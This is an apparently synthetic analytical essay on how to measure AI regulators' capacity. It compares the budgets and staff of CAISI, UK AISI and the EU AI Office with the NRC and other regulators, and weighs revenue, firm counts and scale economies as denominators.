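# Choosing a Denominator for AI Regulator Capacity: Revenue, Investment, Firms or Expected Harm

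## Regulator capacity, neglect and the budgets being compared

Regulator capacity is the money and staff that a public body has for overseeing an industry. Governments have built that capacity over decades for nuclear power, aviation and medicines, but have only begun to do so for artificial intelligence. People who think governments neglect AI oversight often cite the gap between an AI body's budget and either an older regulator's budget or the size of the AI industry.

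An American version of the comparison sets the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's civilian reactors. CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). The NRC requested $971.5 million for the same year in its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2026*, roughly 65 times CAISI's budget.

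The figure alone shows only that the NRC is a far bigger agency than CAISI. The NRC writes binding rules, licenses and inspects reactors and fuel plants, and takes enforcement action. Its remit also covers radioactive materials in hospitals and the transport and storage of waste. CAISI tests AI models, develops evaluation methods and standards, and informs the rest of government about what the models can do. Someone could accept both budgets as about right because inspecting physical plants takes many more people than testing software. Someone else could think CAISI should have the larger budget because AI is spreading through the whole economy while the reactor fleet changes slowly. Comparing the budgets cannot settle this disagreement, which is about how much oversight each industry needs.

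### Capacity, need and the ratio between them

The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulators' Budget* tracks American federal regulation in two units: outlays and full-time-equivalent staff (one full-time equivalent is one person's full-time work for a year). Capacity here means the same two quantities, though neither measures it perfectly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) puts base pay for senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000 in the EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, and at $126,000 to $175,000 in the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research and testing body. Two offices of 100 people at those rates would have different budgets and, quite possibly, different levels of expertise.

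A regulator's need is the capacity it would require to do its job adequately. Any claim that a regulator is underfunded is a claim about its need, which has to be estimated. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House Science Committee considered a bill to put CAISI into law with $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that level "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it fivefold, to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate the amount by costing CAISI's tasks one at a time.

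A capacity ratio divides a regulator's capacity by the industry's revenue, its investment, the number of firms or models in it, or its expected harm, which is the probability of each possible loss times its size, added up over a year. Critics want to know capacity divided by need, which would equal one for a regulator with exactly enough capacity. They can calculate capacity divided by, say, revenue, but revenue is a good substitute for need only to the extent that need rises and falls with it.

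The choice of denominator can matter more than anything else in the comparison. UK AISI gets the equivalent of about $88 million a year, roughly six times what CAISI has. IFP instead compares the budgets as shares of total government spending, and calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British effort. That is 57 times CAISI's budget. The budgets are the same in both calculations, but the gap is nearly ten times wider in the second because the US government spends so much more than the British one. Whether 6 or 57 is the better number depends on whether the need for AI testing grows with the size of the state. There is reason to doubt that it does, because finding out whether a given model can help someone build a biological weapon costs about the same in either country.

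### What neglectedness measures

Neglectedness belongs to a different tool, though people often confuse the two. Effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In the version of this framework where the three can be multiplied, importance is the good done by solving a given share of a problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one more dollar would bring. Multiplying the three cancels the intermediate units and gives the good that one more dollar would do.

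Suppose the world spends $20 million a year on a problem, a 10 per cent increase in spending would solve one per cent of the problem, and solving one per cent is worth $50 million. An extra $1 million then raises spending by 5 per cent, solves half a per cent of the problem and does $25 million of good. If the world already spent $200 million and everything else stayed the same, the extra $1 million would raise spending by only half a per cent and do $2.5 million of good.

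That calculation doesn't include the size of the industry. Its neglectedness term is one divided by the resources already going to the problem, so if AI companies' revenue doubled, AI oversight would be just as neglected. On this reading, the raw comparison between CAISI and the NRC is meaningful without a denominator. An extra $1 million would raise CAISI's budget by 6.7 per cent and the NRC's by 0.1 per cent, and the ratio between those percentages is again 65.

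Industry size enters the framework through importance. A bigger industry can do more damage, so solving a given share of the problem is worth more. If someone divides the budget by industry revenue, calls the result "neglectedness", and then multiplies it by an importance score that already reflects industry size, they count size twice.

The framework's term also assumes diminishing returns. Each doubling of resources produces roughly the same amount of progress, so a dollar achieves less as the total grows. This can fail when resources are very low, because a team may need some minimum size before it produces anything. There is a little evidence on this for CAISI from IFP, which advocates more funding. It judges that detecting hidden backdoors in models and testing models' resistance to attack could absorb many more staff before returns diminished, because both remain open research problems.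 It also expects building tests to take the most work at the start, after which staff could move on to running them.

A harder problem for the 65 to 1 figure is that it uses the budgets of single agencies to measure how neglected a whole problem is. CAISI is only one of the bodies that spend money on understanding the risks of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, has $56 million for AI work in fiscal 2026, including CAISI's appropriation. Adding the loan money that CAISI also draws on and UK AISI's budget brings the total to about $149 million. An extra $1 million would increase that total by 0.7 per cent, about a tenth of the increase for CAISI alone, and counting AI companies' own safety teams would lower the percentage further. A fair treatment of nuclear safety would also have to count plant operators and foreign regulators, so the corrected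 gap between the two fields is unknown.

A capacity ratio instead measures adequacy relative to need, which can move in a different direction from neglectedness. If CAISI's budget stayed at $15 million while the capacity it needs rose from $10 million to $100 million as models became more capable, its adequacy would fall from 150 per cent to 15 per cent, but the neglectedness term would not change. An agency with $900 million that needs $1.8 billion is badly underfunded but hardly neglected by the framework's measure, since one more dollar is a tiny proportional increase in its budget. The framework's measure matters more to someone deciding where to give money, but a legislator deciding whether a regulator can do its job needs the capacity ratio.

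### The budgets

The numerator of any such ratio, the regulator's budget, also needs careful definition. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. Its core funding for fiscal 2026 comes from a line in the statement that accompanied the spending law. In that statement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million to CAISI. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which members of the House sent to the appropriations committees in April, treats the $10 million as part of the $55 million.

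The other $5 million is a loan. The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal agencies' technology, lent $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026, and IFP's total of $15 million implies that half of it falls in each year. But NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records a $4.3 million transfer for IT modernisation in 2025 from the General Services Administration, the agency that houses the fund, and no such transfer in 2026. The 2025 transfer looks like part of the loan. The $15 million is therefore best read as an estimate of what CAISI could spend in the year, of which $10 million is recurring.

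For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the White House requested $27 million for CAISI: a base of $11 million and an increase of $16 million, with 34 new positions. NIST expects the increase to let it publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, in 2027 instead of four. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, and the House Science Committee advanced it unanimously, but an authorisation of this kind only permits spending. The money has to come through an appropriations act. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text for that act on 12 November. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives NIST $1.1 billion in total and no separate figure for CAISI. The rival House bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, a cut of $119 million, according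 to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels as unsettled, with the current stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Fiscal 2026 is therefore the last year for which Congress has set a figure.

CAISI's headcount is harder to determine because NIST reports staff for its AI work as a whole. The total for fiscal 2026 is 82 full-time equivalents, and CAISI accounts for some fraction of them.

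The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a republished New York Times report, puts UK AISI's backing at £360 million, about $480 million, and in the same sentence gives CAISI's funding as $10 million for this year. The British figure is a total, while the American one is annual. The AI Security Institute's website gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, or $88 million at the New York Times report's exchange rate, so £360 million would last about five and a half years at the present rate. Dividing the British total by CAISI's $15 million gives 32 to 1, but the annual figures give about 6 to 1. The institute also reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing infrastructure, which it lists separately from its funding. CAISI has to cover computing costs from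 its budget, so the real gap is probably somewhat wider than 6 to 1.

The usable figure for the EU is staff. Gardhouse and colleagues count 125 people in the AI Office in late 2025, just short of its target of 140. They are spread over six units, including one for robotics and one for AI for social benefit. The AI Safety unit, which matters most for general-purpose models, must therefore be a good deal smaller than 125. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for those models wanted 100 people in that unit alone. National authorities share the enforcement of the wider AI Act, and Germany's draft law proposes 100 posts for its own body, so a European total would be larger.

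The NRC's numbers are the firmest. For fiscal 2026, it requested $971.5 million and 2,792 full-time equivalents, 129 fewer than the year before. *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports a fiscal 2027 request of $892.3 million and 2,606 staff, just over 8 per cent less money than Congress enacted for 2026. That implies an enacted 2026 budget of about $970 million, so using the 2026 request instead makes no practical difference.

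| Body | Annual money | Staff | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $15 million (up to $10 million appropriated, about $5 million from a loan) | Part of the 82 full-time equivalents in NIST's AI work | Fiscal 2026 |
| CAISI | $27 million | 34 new positions | Fiscal 2027 request; Congress undecided in early December 2026 |
| UK AISI | £66 million (about $88 million) | More than 100 technical staff | Per financial year |
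| EU AI Office | Staff figure only | 125 in the whole office | Late 2025 |
| NRC | $971.5 million | 2,792 full-time equivalents | Fiscal 2026 request |
| NRC | $892.3 million | 2,606 full-time equivalents | Fiscal 2027 request |

Two other American regulators are natural comparators. One is the safety arm of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and oversees airlines. Its budget has to be counted separately because most of the FAA's money goes on running air traffic control. The other is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), counting only the two programmes that review drugs and medical devices and leaving out its work on food and tobacco. The FAA's safety arm costs more than a billion dollars a year, and so do the two FDA programmes together. These are order-of-magnitude figures, too rough for calculating ratios, so the worked comparison uses the NRC.

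The ratio of the NRC's budget to CAISI's depends heavily on which funds are counted. It is 97 to 1 if only CAISI's appropriation is counted and 65 to 1 if the loan is included. If Congress granted both agencies their fiscal 2027 requests, the ratio would fall to 33 to 1, almost entirely because of CAISI's increase. Counting only the NRC's reactor safety programme, at $502.3 million, also lowers the 65 to 1 ratio for 2026 to about 33 to 1, but it leaves out the agency's overheads. The ratio is only about 10 to 1 for taxpayer money, because the NRC planned to recover $819.4 million of its 2026 budget from fees on the companies it licenses. The gross budget is the right figure for judging capacity, because fees fund inspectors just as taxes do.

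Neither CAISI nor UK AISI is legally a regulator. The Star notes that the British institute has no regulatory power, and the George Washington University list of federal regulators includes the NRC, the FAA and the FDA but not NIST. Other agencies, which CAISI's budget does not cover, also oversee AI. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes AI companies facing export-control threats, licensing requirements and negotiations with many government bodies. Counting those agencies would raise the American AI ratio by the same factor under every denominator, so it would not change how the denominators compare. The numerators therefore stay at $15 million for CAISI, £66 million for UK AISI, 125 staff for the EU AI Office and $971.5 million for the NRC.

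## When dividing by industry size gives a fair comparison

Critics who divide a regulator's budget by the size of its industry, find a lower ratio than an older regulator's and conclude that governments are neglecting the industry rely on four premises:

1. The denominator rises and falls with the regulator's need.
2. Need rises in proportion to the denominator, and at the same rate in both industries.
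3. The comparator (the established regulator whose ratio serves as the yardstick) has about the capacity it needs.
4. The two budgets pay for the same kind of work.

If all four conditions hold, the conclusion follows by arithmetic. Suppose an aviation regulator has exactly the budget it needs, equal to 0.5 per cent of airline revenue. An AI regulator doing the same kind of work would then need 0.5 per cent of AI revenue, and one with 0.05 per cent would have a tenth of the capacity it needs. "Neglect" here means too little capacity for the job, not "neglectedness" as effective altruists use the term.

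Dividing by revenue assumes that a regulator's need for capacity rises with industry revenue, and that it rises in proportion. The second premise includes the first, but it helps to separate them because the remedies differ. If need is unrelated to revenue, the critic has to find another denominator. If need rises with revenue but more slowly, the critic can keep revenue and correct for scale.

### A ranking that reverses

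Two invented industries show how much depends on the choice of denominator. Industry A has revenue of $10 billion, 100 firms and a regulator with a budget of $50 million a year. Industry B has revenue of $200 billion, five firms and a regulator with a budget of $200 million a year. A's regulator has five times as much funding per dollar of revenue (0.5 per cent against 0.1 per cent), but B's has 80 times as much per firm ($40 million against $0.5 million).

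Changing the budgets a little would not remove the conflict. On any budget between $2.5 million and $1 billion, B's regulator would trail A's per dollar of revenue but lead it per firm. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom because the average firm in B is 400 times as large as the average firm in A. If the average firm were the same size in both industries, dividing by revenue and dividing by firms would always give the same ranking. The problem is therefore worst when comparing a concentrated industry with a fragmented one.

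### What need tracks

The evidence on what regulators' resource needs depend on is indirect, and some of the best comes from finance. In *Variation in the Intensity of Financial Regulation* (2005 working paper, published 2007), Howell Jackson found neither good data on how much countries spent on financial regulation nor a developed theory of how much they ought to spend. He did find that regulation cost substantially more in the United States than in most other countries, even after he adjusted for the size of American markets. But without a theory of the right level, this could equally mean that the United States spent too much or that other countries spent too little.

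Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, collected 2005 staff numbers and budgets for securities regulators around the world. They divided staff by population and budgets by gross domestic product (GDP). Their main sample has both figures for 34 countries, many of which rank differently on the two measures.

| Country | Staff per million people | Rank of 34 | Budget per $1 billion of GDP | Rank of 34 |
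|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 315.1 | 1 | $473,894 | 1 |
| Canada | 38.9 | 3 | $82,706 | 11 |
| United States | 23.8 | 4 | $83,232 | 10 |
| Belgium | 13.8 | 12 | $27,276 | 29 |
| Peru | 5.3 | 23 | $108,353 | 7 |
| Nigeria | 4.3 | 28 | $339,678 | 2 |
| Kenya | 0.9 | 34 | $88,286 | 8 |

The staff and budget measures have a correlation of 0.69, but they differ sharply for Kenya's regulator, which is the worst resourced of the 34 by staff and slightly better resourced than America's by budget.

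Switching from staff per person to budget over GDP changes the numerator as well as the denominator. Budget over GDP equals staff per person multiplied by the regulator's spending per staff member, expressed as a multiple of GDP per person, so the comparison shifts when that multiple differs between countries. It was about 3.5 in the United States and about 95 in Kenya, perhaps because poor countries have to pay closer to international prices for lawyers and computers. Some of the data may also be wrong. Nigeria's ratio of budget to GDP was four times the American one, and Jackson and Roe suspected a misplaced decimal point, corruption or overstaffing.

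Jackson and Roe mainly wanted to find out whether regulators' resources predict how well markets do. Earlier economists had scored regulators on their formal legal powers and concluded that public enforcement mattered little. Jackson and Roe instead measured regulators' budgets and staffing. They compared countries on the value of their stock markets, trading volume, the number of listed companies and new share offerings, controlling for factors such as national income and the quality of the courts. The staffing ratio had a statistically significant positive association with these outcomes in 19 of 20 regressions, and the budget ratio did in all of them. On their estimates, an average country that raised its budget ratio by one standard deviation (about $109,000 per billion dollars of GDP) would have a stock market nearly twice as large.

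The result weakened under a method that gives less weight to extreme cases such as Hong Kong. Staffing was then significant in 8 of 20 regressions and budgets in 11. Neither ratio was closely related to how efficient or stable a country's markets were.

This is decent evidence that capacity matters, but weaker evidence that GDP is the right denominator. Luxembourg and Hong Kong have high ratios partly because finance makes up so much of their economies. If governments give bigger markets bigger regulators, a high ratio to GDP may show only that the industry is large. Jackson and Roe expected causation to run both ways, although they noted that Congress cut funding for the US securities regulator during the 1990s boom and raised it after the Enron scandals. In *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Jackson and Jeffery Zhang assess the literature that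 Jackson helped to start. They concede that comparing countries at a single moment is a poor way to establish causes, but argue that better data and methods have since shown that enforcement improves markets.

Jackson and Roe also did not find a level of resources that was enough. When they tested for diminishing returns, the benefit of extra resources shrank slightly in some models but stayed positive throughout the range they observed. Researchers can use their data to rank regulators against each other, but not to calculate how much a regulator needs.

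The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, records how many hours its supervisors work on each bank. In *The Economics of Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2016) matched those hours to the banks' characteristics. Hours rose with a bank's assets, its riskiness and the number of legal entities in its group. After controlling for assets, they found no sign that banks with more employees received more hours. Assets are therefore a more defensible denominator for bank supervision than headcount.

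Bank supervisors spent more hours on riskier banks as well as larger ones. They rate banks from 1 (safest) to 5. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), a summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that a bank rated 3 received 66 per cent more hours than a bank rated 1, about the same increase as for a doubling of assets. A ratio of hours to assets would make the riskier bank look generously supervised, although the extra hours were only a response to its risk. Dividing by AI revenue has the same defect, because it counts a dollar earned from a customer-service chatbot the same as a dollar earned from a model that could help someone build a weapon.

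The hours spent supervising each bank reflect how supervisors divided the staff they had, which may differ from what each bank needed. When a larger share of a Federal Reserve district's bank assets was in distress, supervisors moved hours away from small banks, though nothing suggests those banks needed less attention than before.

### Fixed costs and economies of scale

Suppose that revenue, or some other denominator, does track need. Equal ratios can still mislead if need does not rise in exact proportion to it. A simple model makes the condition precise:

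need = a + c × D^β

D is the denominator and a is the fixed cost of having a regulator at all. The constant c sets how much oversight each unit of industry requires. The elasticity β is the percentage by which the variable part of need rises when D rises by one per cent. Dividing the whole expression by D gives the ratio that an adequately funded regulator would have:

need ÷ D = a ÷ D + c × D^(β − 1)

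If a is zero and β is one, this reduces to c, whatever the size of the industry. Under any other values the adequate ratio changes with size, and equal ratios no longer mean equal adequacy. (With a fixed cost and β above one, two industries of different sizes can happen to need the same ratio, but only by coincidence.)

Suppose every regulator needs a fixed $50 million plus 0.1 per cent of its industry's revenue. Industry A, with revenue of $10 billion, then needs a $60 million regulator, or 0.6 per cent of revenue. Industry B, with $200 billion, needs a $250 million regulator, or 0.125 per cent. If their budgets are $50 million and $200 million, A's regulator has 83 per cent of what it needs and B's has 80 per cent. The two are almost equally well funded, even though A's budget is five times B's as a share of revenue. Raising B's regulator to A's share would take a budget of $1 billion,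 four times what it needs.

The constant c is a separate problem because it can't be estimated for one industry using evidence from another. If a dollar of AI revenue creates half as much work for a regulator as a dollar of reactor revenue, an adequate AI regulator would have half the ratio of an adequate nuclear one. Anyone who sets a staffing target for AI by scaling up an older regulator's staff in proportion to revenue assumes that a is zero, β is one and c is the same in both industries.

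Somebody has to draft the rules and build the first test whether the industry has one firm or fifty, so it is plausible that some of a regulator's costs are fixed. In *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation*, Mulligan and Shleifer (2005) assumed in their model that setting up and running a regulatory institution has a fixed cost, which implies that places with larger populations are more likely to have any given regulation. Jackson and Roe's data fit this idea, since larger economies tended to have lower budgets relative to GDP. Japan and Germany rank 32nd and 33rd of the 34 countries on this measure, though the United States, at tenth, is a large exception.

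Several estimates of β for bank supervision are below one. Schüler and Heinemann (2005), in *The Costs of Supervisory Fragmentation in Europe*, estimated that one per cent more supervisory output raises costs by about 0.5 per cent. In the Federal Reserve data, banks with more than about $10 billion of assets received about 1,500 supervisory hours a quarter and smaller banks about 100. Doubling a bank's assets raised its hours by 62 per cent, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.7. Eisenbach and his co-authors checked this against the fees that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another American bank regulator, sets to reflect its estimated costs. Those fees rise with size at nearly the same rate.

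The hours spent on a bank reflect both how much work it takes and how much priority supervisors give it. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) is an attempt to separate the two. In its model, supervisors divide a fixed stock of hours to minimise banks' chances of distress, giving some banks more weight than others. The estimated elasticity of work with respect to size was about 0.6, so a bank 10 per cent larger takes only about 6 per cent more work. But in these later estimates hours rose one-for-one with size, because supervisors gave large banks enough extra weight to offset the economies of scale. After 2008 supervisors shifted further towards large banks, and the risk of distress fell at those banks but rose by more at small ones.

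The right β for the need model depends on what counts as regulating "adequately." If the regulator must hold every bank to the same risk of distress, β is about 0.6, and simple ratios will make the regulators of large firms look underfunded. If it must also keep the largest banks safer than the rest because their failure would do more damage, β is closer to one, and the simple ratio gives a fairer comparison. People who worry about catastrophic risks from a few AI companies have reason to prefer the second definition, but they would have to argue for it, since the cost data alone support the lower β.

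These elasticities describe single banks, and an industry can grow either by adding firms or by having bigger ones. With n equal firms sharing a total size D, and no fixed cost, the model gives:

need = c × n^(1 − β) × D^β

At a β of 0.6, doubling the number of firms while each stays the same size doubles the need for oversight, but doubling the size of every firm raises it by only 52 per cent. One corollary in the 2016 paper is that breaking up large banks would raise the total cost of supervising them. For the invented industries, the formula implies that B needs only 1.8 times as much oversight as A, despite having 20 times the revenue. B's regulator has four times the budget of A's, so it would be about 2.2 times as well funded relative to need. By the revenue ratio, A's regulator was five times as well funded as B's, and in the fixed-cost example the two were roughly level.

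### Comparators that are short of money

The regulators used for comparison may themselves be underfunded. In January 2021 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed economic regulators, which oversee sectors such as energy, transport and water. It asked whether they had had enough money to fulfil all their duties over the previous five years, and 56 answered. The OECD's *Financial resources* reports that 35 per cent of transport regulators had lacked funds, compared with 8 per cent of energy regulators. The figure was 27 per cent for regulators of a single sector and 8 per cent for those covering several. It was highest, at 41 per cent, for regulators funded by both fees and the national budget.

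Most regulators reported having enough money, whatever its source. They were judging themselves, though, and a regulator that hopes for a bigger budget has a reason to report a shortage. The pandemic was reducing fee income and diverting public money when the survey went out, which may explain part of the transport figure. Still, a critic who picks a transport regulator for comparison has roughly a one in three chance of picking one that thinks it has too little.

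Evidence from the Federal Reserve doesn't depend on a regulator's opinion of itself. Its supervisors spend more hours on riskier banks, so a simple comparison could make supervision look harmful. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) therefore used differences in hours that did not come from the bank's own risk. Some arose because other banks in the same district needed attention, and others because small, well-rated banks face a full examination only every second year. Doubling the hours at a bank cut its chance of failing, or of receiving a failing rating, by 2.3 percentage points the following year, from an average of 5.3 per cent.

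The Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half after the 2007–09 financial crisis. The paper estimates that bank distress would have been about 10 per cent lower during the crisis and its immediate aftermath if the Federal Reserve had had its 2014 staff in 2007. A benchmark for adequate supervision based on its 2007 ratio would have been too low. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the benefits of extra supervisors would exceed their cost, which is close to the test an economist would use for whether a regulator has enough staff.

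There is a good reply to all this, which is that an underfunded comparator still sets a lower bound. The reply is easiest to see with the premises written as one equation:

adequacy of the AI regulator = (its ratio ÷ the comparator's ratio) × the comparator's adequacy × (need per dollar in the comparator's industry ÷ need per dollar in AI)

Suppose an AI regulator has a tenth of the comparator's resources per dollar of industry size, and the two industries need the same oversight per dollar. If the comparator has everything it needs, the AI regulator has 10 per cent of what it needs. If the comparator has only 80 per cent, the AI regulator has 8 per cent. A critic who treats an under-resourced comparator as adequate therefore understates the AI regulator's shortage.

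The reply fails if the comparator is overfunded. The White House evidently thinks the NRC can manage with about 8 per cent less, but an excess of that size hardly matters against a tenfold gap. The AI regulator in the example would have enough only if the comparator had ten times the budget it needs.

Differences in scale could weaken the critic's case more than overfunding does. If the AI industry is 20 times as large as the comparator's because its firms are 20 times as large, the 0.6 elasticity implies that the comparator's industry needs 3.3 times as much oversight per dollar. An AI regulator with a tenth of the comparator's ratio then has 33 per cent of what it needs, rather than 10 per cent. This correction would eliminate a gap of 3.3 to 1, but a hundredfold gap could remain even with considerable error in the premises.

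### Budgets that pay for different work

Dividing by industry size does not by itself make two budgets comparable. *A Preliminary Look at State Structures for Regulating Financial Services* (Brown and Buckley, 2019) explains that scholars often discount comparisons of what national regulators cost because countries differ in their laws, how intensively they regulate and how complex their markets are. The paper compares American states instead. The states run more than 100 agencies that regulate similar banks, insurers and securities firms, but they organise those agencies in six different ways.

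Even regulators with the same job are hard to compare. Many countries have one body for banking, insurance and securities, so Jackson and Roe had to work out how much of that body dealt with securities. For 15 countries in their largest staffing sample, they could only apply the typical share from other countries. When they checked this method against countries with real figures, it came close in about a third of cases and missed in the rest, about as often too high as too low. Some countries also leave part of the work to industry bodies that regulate their own members, and those bodies' spending may not appear in any public budget.

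Regulators with similar budgets can also use them differently. Jackson and Roe note that the American and British securities regulators had similar resources, but the American regulator imposed more public sanctions while the British one concentrated on other kinds of supervision.

CAISI and the NRC differ far more, because CAISI doesn't license or inspect anyone. To make the numerators comparable, a critic would have to compare CAISI with the part of the NRC that does research and develops standards, or add to CAISI's budget what other American agencies spend on enforcing the law against AI companies. Either correction would narrow the gap.

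CAISI and UK AISI are a better match, and they study largely the same companies' models. Dividing both budgets by those companies' total revenue, or by the number of companies, would leave the ratio between the budgets at about 6 to 1, so the comparison needs no denominator. It still depends on the British budget being about right, which nobody has yet shown.

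## Industry revenue as the denominator

Comparing CAISI or UK AISI with a nuclear or aviation regulator requires a denominator, and revenue is the easiest one to find. People use it as a stand-in for the amount of activity a regulator has to watch, since an industry that sells more probably has more customers and more that can go wrong. They also use it as a stand-in for the industry's ability to pay for its own oversight.

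Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, so it tracks activity only when prices are stable. If an AI company halves its price and customers respond by using its models twice as much, its revenue stays the same while the regulator has twice as much use to watch. Conversely, when power prices jump in a cold winter, nuclear operators often earn more for running their reactors exactly as before.

Ability to pay depends more on profits and cash than on sales. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and filed in October 2026 to list its shares, had revenue of $16.956 billion in the third quarter but made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. It also had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. In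 the third quarter, Anthropic earned revenue equal to CAISI's annual budget about every two hours. AI companies could afford a much larger regulator, but that does not show how large the regulator should be.

### Scaling auditors to a $25 billion industry

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used revenue to estimate how many staff an AI regulator would need. Their main question was whether governments should audit advanced AI themselves or leave the work to private auditors. They counted the public staff who audit in nine existing regimes, eight American and one European. They defined auditing as collecting and judging evidence about a firm or product, so they left out staff who develop the tests and rules.

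In the aviation example, Stein and colleagues started with the FAA's workforce plan, which lists 5,140 people in Flight Standards and 1,354 in Aircraft Certification but doesn't show how many of them audit. They assumed that each unit divides its people equally among its listed tasks, which gave 1,822 auditors. They divided that by $63 billion, their estimate of the commercial-aircraft part of the American aerospace market, to get 28.92 auditors per billion dollars of revenue. Multiplying that rate by $25 billion, Statista's estimate of the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024, gave 723 auditors, which they reported as a range of 600 to 900.

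| Regime | Auditing staff | Revenue base | Staff per $1 billion | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 36 | About $0.36 billion | 66.67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | $63 billion | 28.92 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | 11 | $0.81 billion | 13.58 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $184.6 billion | 6.54 | 100–200 |
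| Radio devices | 8 | $33.5 billion | 0.24 | Under 30 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | $160.8 billion | 0.19 | Under 30 |

The highest rate is about 350 times the lowest, so a staffing estimate for AI depends almost entirely on which regime AI resembles. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies do more of the auditing themselves, and employ more auditors, where an industry is concentrated and where its risks are severe, uncertain and expensive to check. They concluded that if AI fits that description, a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of auditors.

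Their own scoring left open whether AI fits it. They rated each industry from 1 to 3 on seven features, including the harm it could do to outsiders and the sensitivity of the information an auditor would see, and averaged the ratings. Credit ratings scored 1.5, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI scored anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous one takes it to be. With the same revenue figure, someone who thinks AI is about as dangerous as credit ratings can use this method to justify five auditors, while someone who thinks it is as dangerous as nuclear power can justify 1,700.

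Stein and colleagues called their calculation "only a first, simplistic estimate" and warned that the size of the AI industry doesn't necessarily correlate with the demand for audits. Any revenue ratio assumes that it does. They also described how existing regimes are staffed but did not measure whether those regimes work, so their rates would reproduce any understaffing.

### What the rates divide by

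The inputs deserve a closer look than the totals, because several of the rates come from an odd choice of revenue.

The nuclear row has the biggest effect. Its 36 staff are a third of the 108 people that the NRC assigned to a group of reactor security duties. Its denominator is an estimate of what American nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity products, not their electricity sales. The estimate was derived from a market-research figure for the whole energy sector by assuming equal shares for each category. The equivalent for AI would be what AI companies spend on security, which is a small fraction of their revenue. Multiplying a rate per dollar of security spending by AI companies' total sales mixes two different measures.

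Electricity sales give a rough estimate of the error. American reactors generate roughly 780 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would sell for about $35 billion at an assumed wholesale price of 4.5 cents. Thirty-six auditors for $35 billion in sales is about one per billion dollars. At that ratio, a $25 billion AI industry would need 26 auditors instead of 1,250 to 2,000.

The printed figures in this row do not agree with each other either. Thirty-six staff divided by $0.36 billion is 100 per billion, but the paper gives 66.67. A staff of 24 would produce that rate, so the paper may count two of the three duties in one place and all three in another. The radio row has a similar slip. Its 0.24 comes from dividing eight staff by worldwide sales of $33.5 billion, although the paper notes that the United States accounts for 29 per cent of those sales. Using American sales would give 0.82. The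 conclusion is the same with either figure, because the scaled number stays under 30.

The aviation rate is sounder but still depends on which businesses count as part of the industry. Flight Standards inspects airlines as well as certifying the people and equipment that fly, yet the $63 billion covers only aircraft. American airlines take in roughly $250 billion a year, and adding that to the denominator would cut the rate from 28.92 to about 5.8, slightly below the rate for medical devices. The medical device rate is itself probably too low, since it divides a 2018 staff count by a 2024 revenue forecast, and the FDA's device centre may well have hired in between.

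The credit rating figure is small because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, oversees the private agencies that rate bonds and does not rate bonds itself. This lets 30 staff cover a large market. An AI regulator could also be small if it accredited private auditors, but not if it tested every model itself, even if the industry's revenue were the same in both cases.

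These corrections do not fully cancel out. The aviation and device rates hold up best and are the ones worth using for 2026, though a defensible change to the denominator shifts the aviation rate by a factor of five.

### The same sum with 2026 revenue

The AI industry has outgrown the $25 billion figure. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, adds together the run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI, meaning their recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. The total roughly tripled in 2024, from $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion, and grew more than fourfold in 2025, to $30 billion. By August 2026 it had grown another 3.5-fold, to $105 billion.

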